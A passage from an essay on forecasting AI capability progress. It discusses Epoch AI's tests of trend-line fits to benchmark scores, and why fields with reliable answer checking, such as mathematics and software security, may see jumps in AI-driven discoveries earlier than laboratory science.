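Epoch AI tested this approach in April 2026. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier scores on each of four capability measures, then checked how well they predicted the later scores, mainly over six months. On three of the measures, the best overall choice was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. A single straight line was best on the fourth. Some accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the results don't rule out acceleration.

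However, fitting two lines depends on hindsight. Reasoning models brought an immediate jump and then improved two to three times as fast, and a forecaster who fitted one line in mid-2024 would have missed both changes. Capability measures may also tend to produce straight lines because of how they are built. dprkay points out that people design new benchmarks based on what models can already do, and developers train models in response to benchmarks.

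Even a perfect forecast of general ability wouldn't be enough to predict how many problems a model will solve, since equal gains in ability can make very different numbers of problems solvable. I would use the trend line to estimate how strong the next model will be, and the three-part forecast to estimate what it might solve. The trend line better predicts whether a model will be useful for ordinary work, where ability on many kinds of task matters. For a particular threshold, such as the first proof of a famous conjecture, the trend line gives too narrow a range.

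### Jumps in other fields

Computers can check formal proofs, an advantage that many other fields lack. A developer can run a model thousands of times and automatically keep only the successes, and can also reward correct answers during training. The clear accelerations Epoch AI found were on measures dominated by mathematics and programming, and it warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

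Suppose a model answers hard questions correctly 2% of the time. In mathematics, a perfect checker finds the two correct proofs in every hundred attempts. In another field, reviewers might accept every correct answer and also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of a hundred answers, they would accept two correct ones and about five wrong ones, so only 29% of the accepted answers would be right. If the model's success rate rose to 50%, 95% of the accepted answers would be right.

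A model can start a burst in mathematics while most of its answers are still wrong, but in a field with imperfect checks it has to become much more reliable first. This suggests that other fields will often see jumps later than mathematics does, rather than not at all. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture came from a general-purpose model with no special training for mathematics, so some of the underlying improvement should carry over to other fields, though gains from writing better Lean probably won't.

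Software security is the closest match, because a tester can often show that a flaw is real by exploiting it. Cunningham and Rush found the sharpest rise in discoveries there, a likely rise in mathematics and no rise in optimisation. The optimisation result suggests that checkability alone is not enough for a forecast, since a computer can easily time a faster program. The number of improvements within reach and the money people spend looking for them also matter.

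Much laboratory science relies on slow or expensive tests. If an experiment takes three months, a better model can immediately propose more promising experiments, but the results will still arrive over the following months. A jump in ability would then look like a gradual rise in discoveries. A forecaster who sees a burst in mathematics should assign a higher probability to a burst in software security within months. In a field like drug development, the first sign would more likely be a higher success rate in early experiments than a sudden increase in approved drugs.
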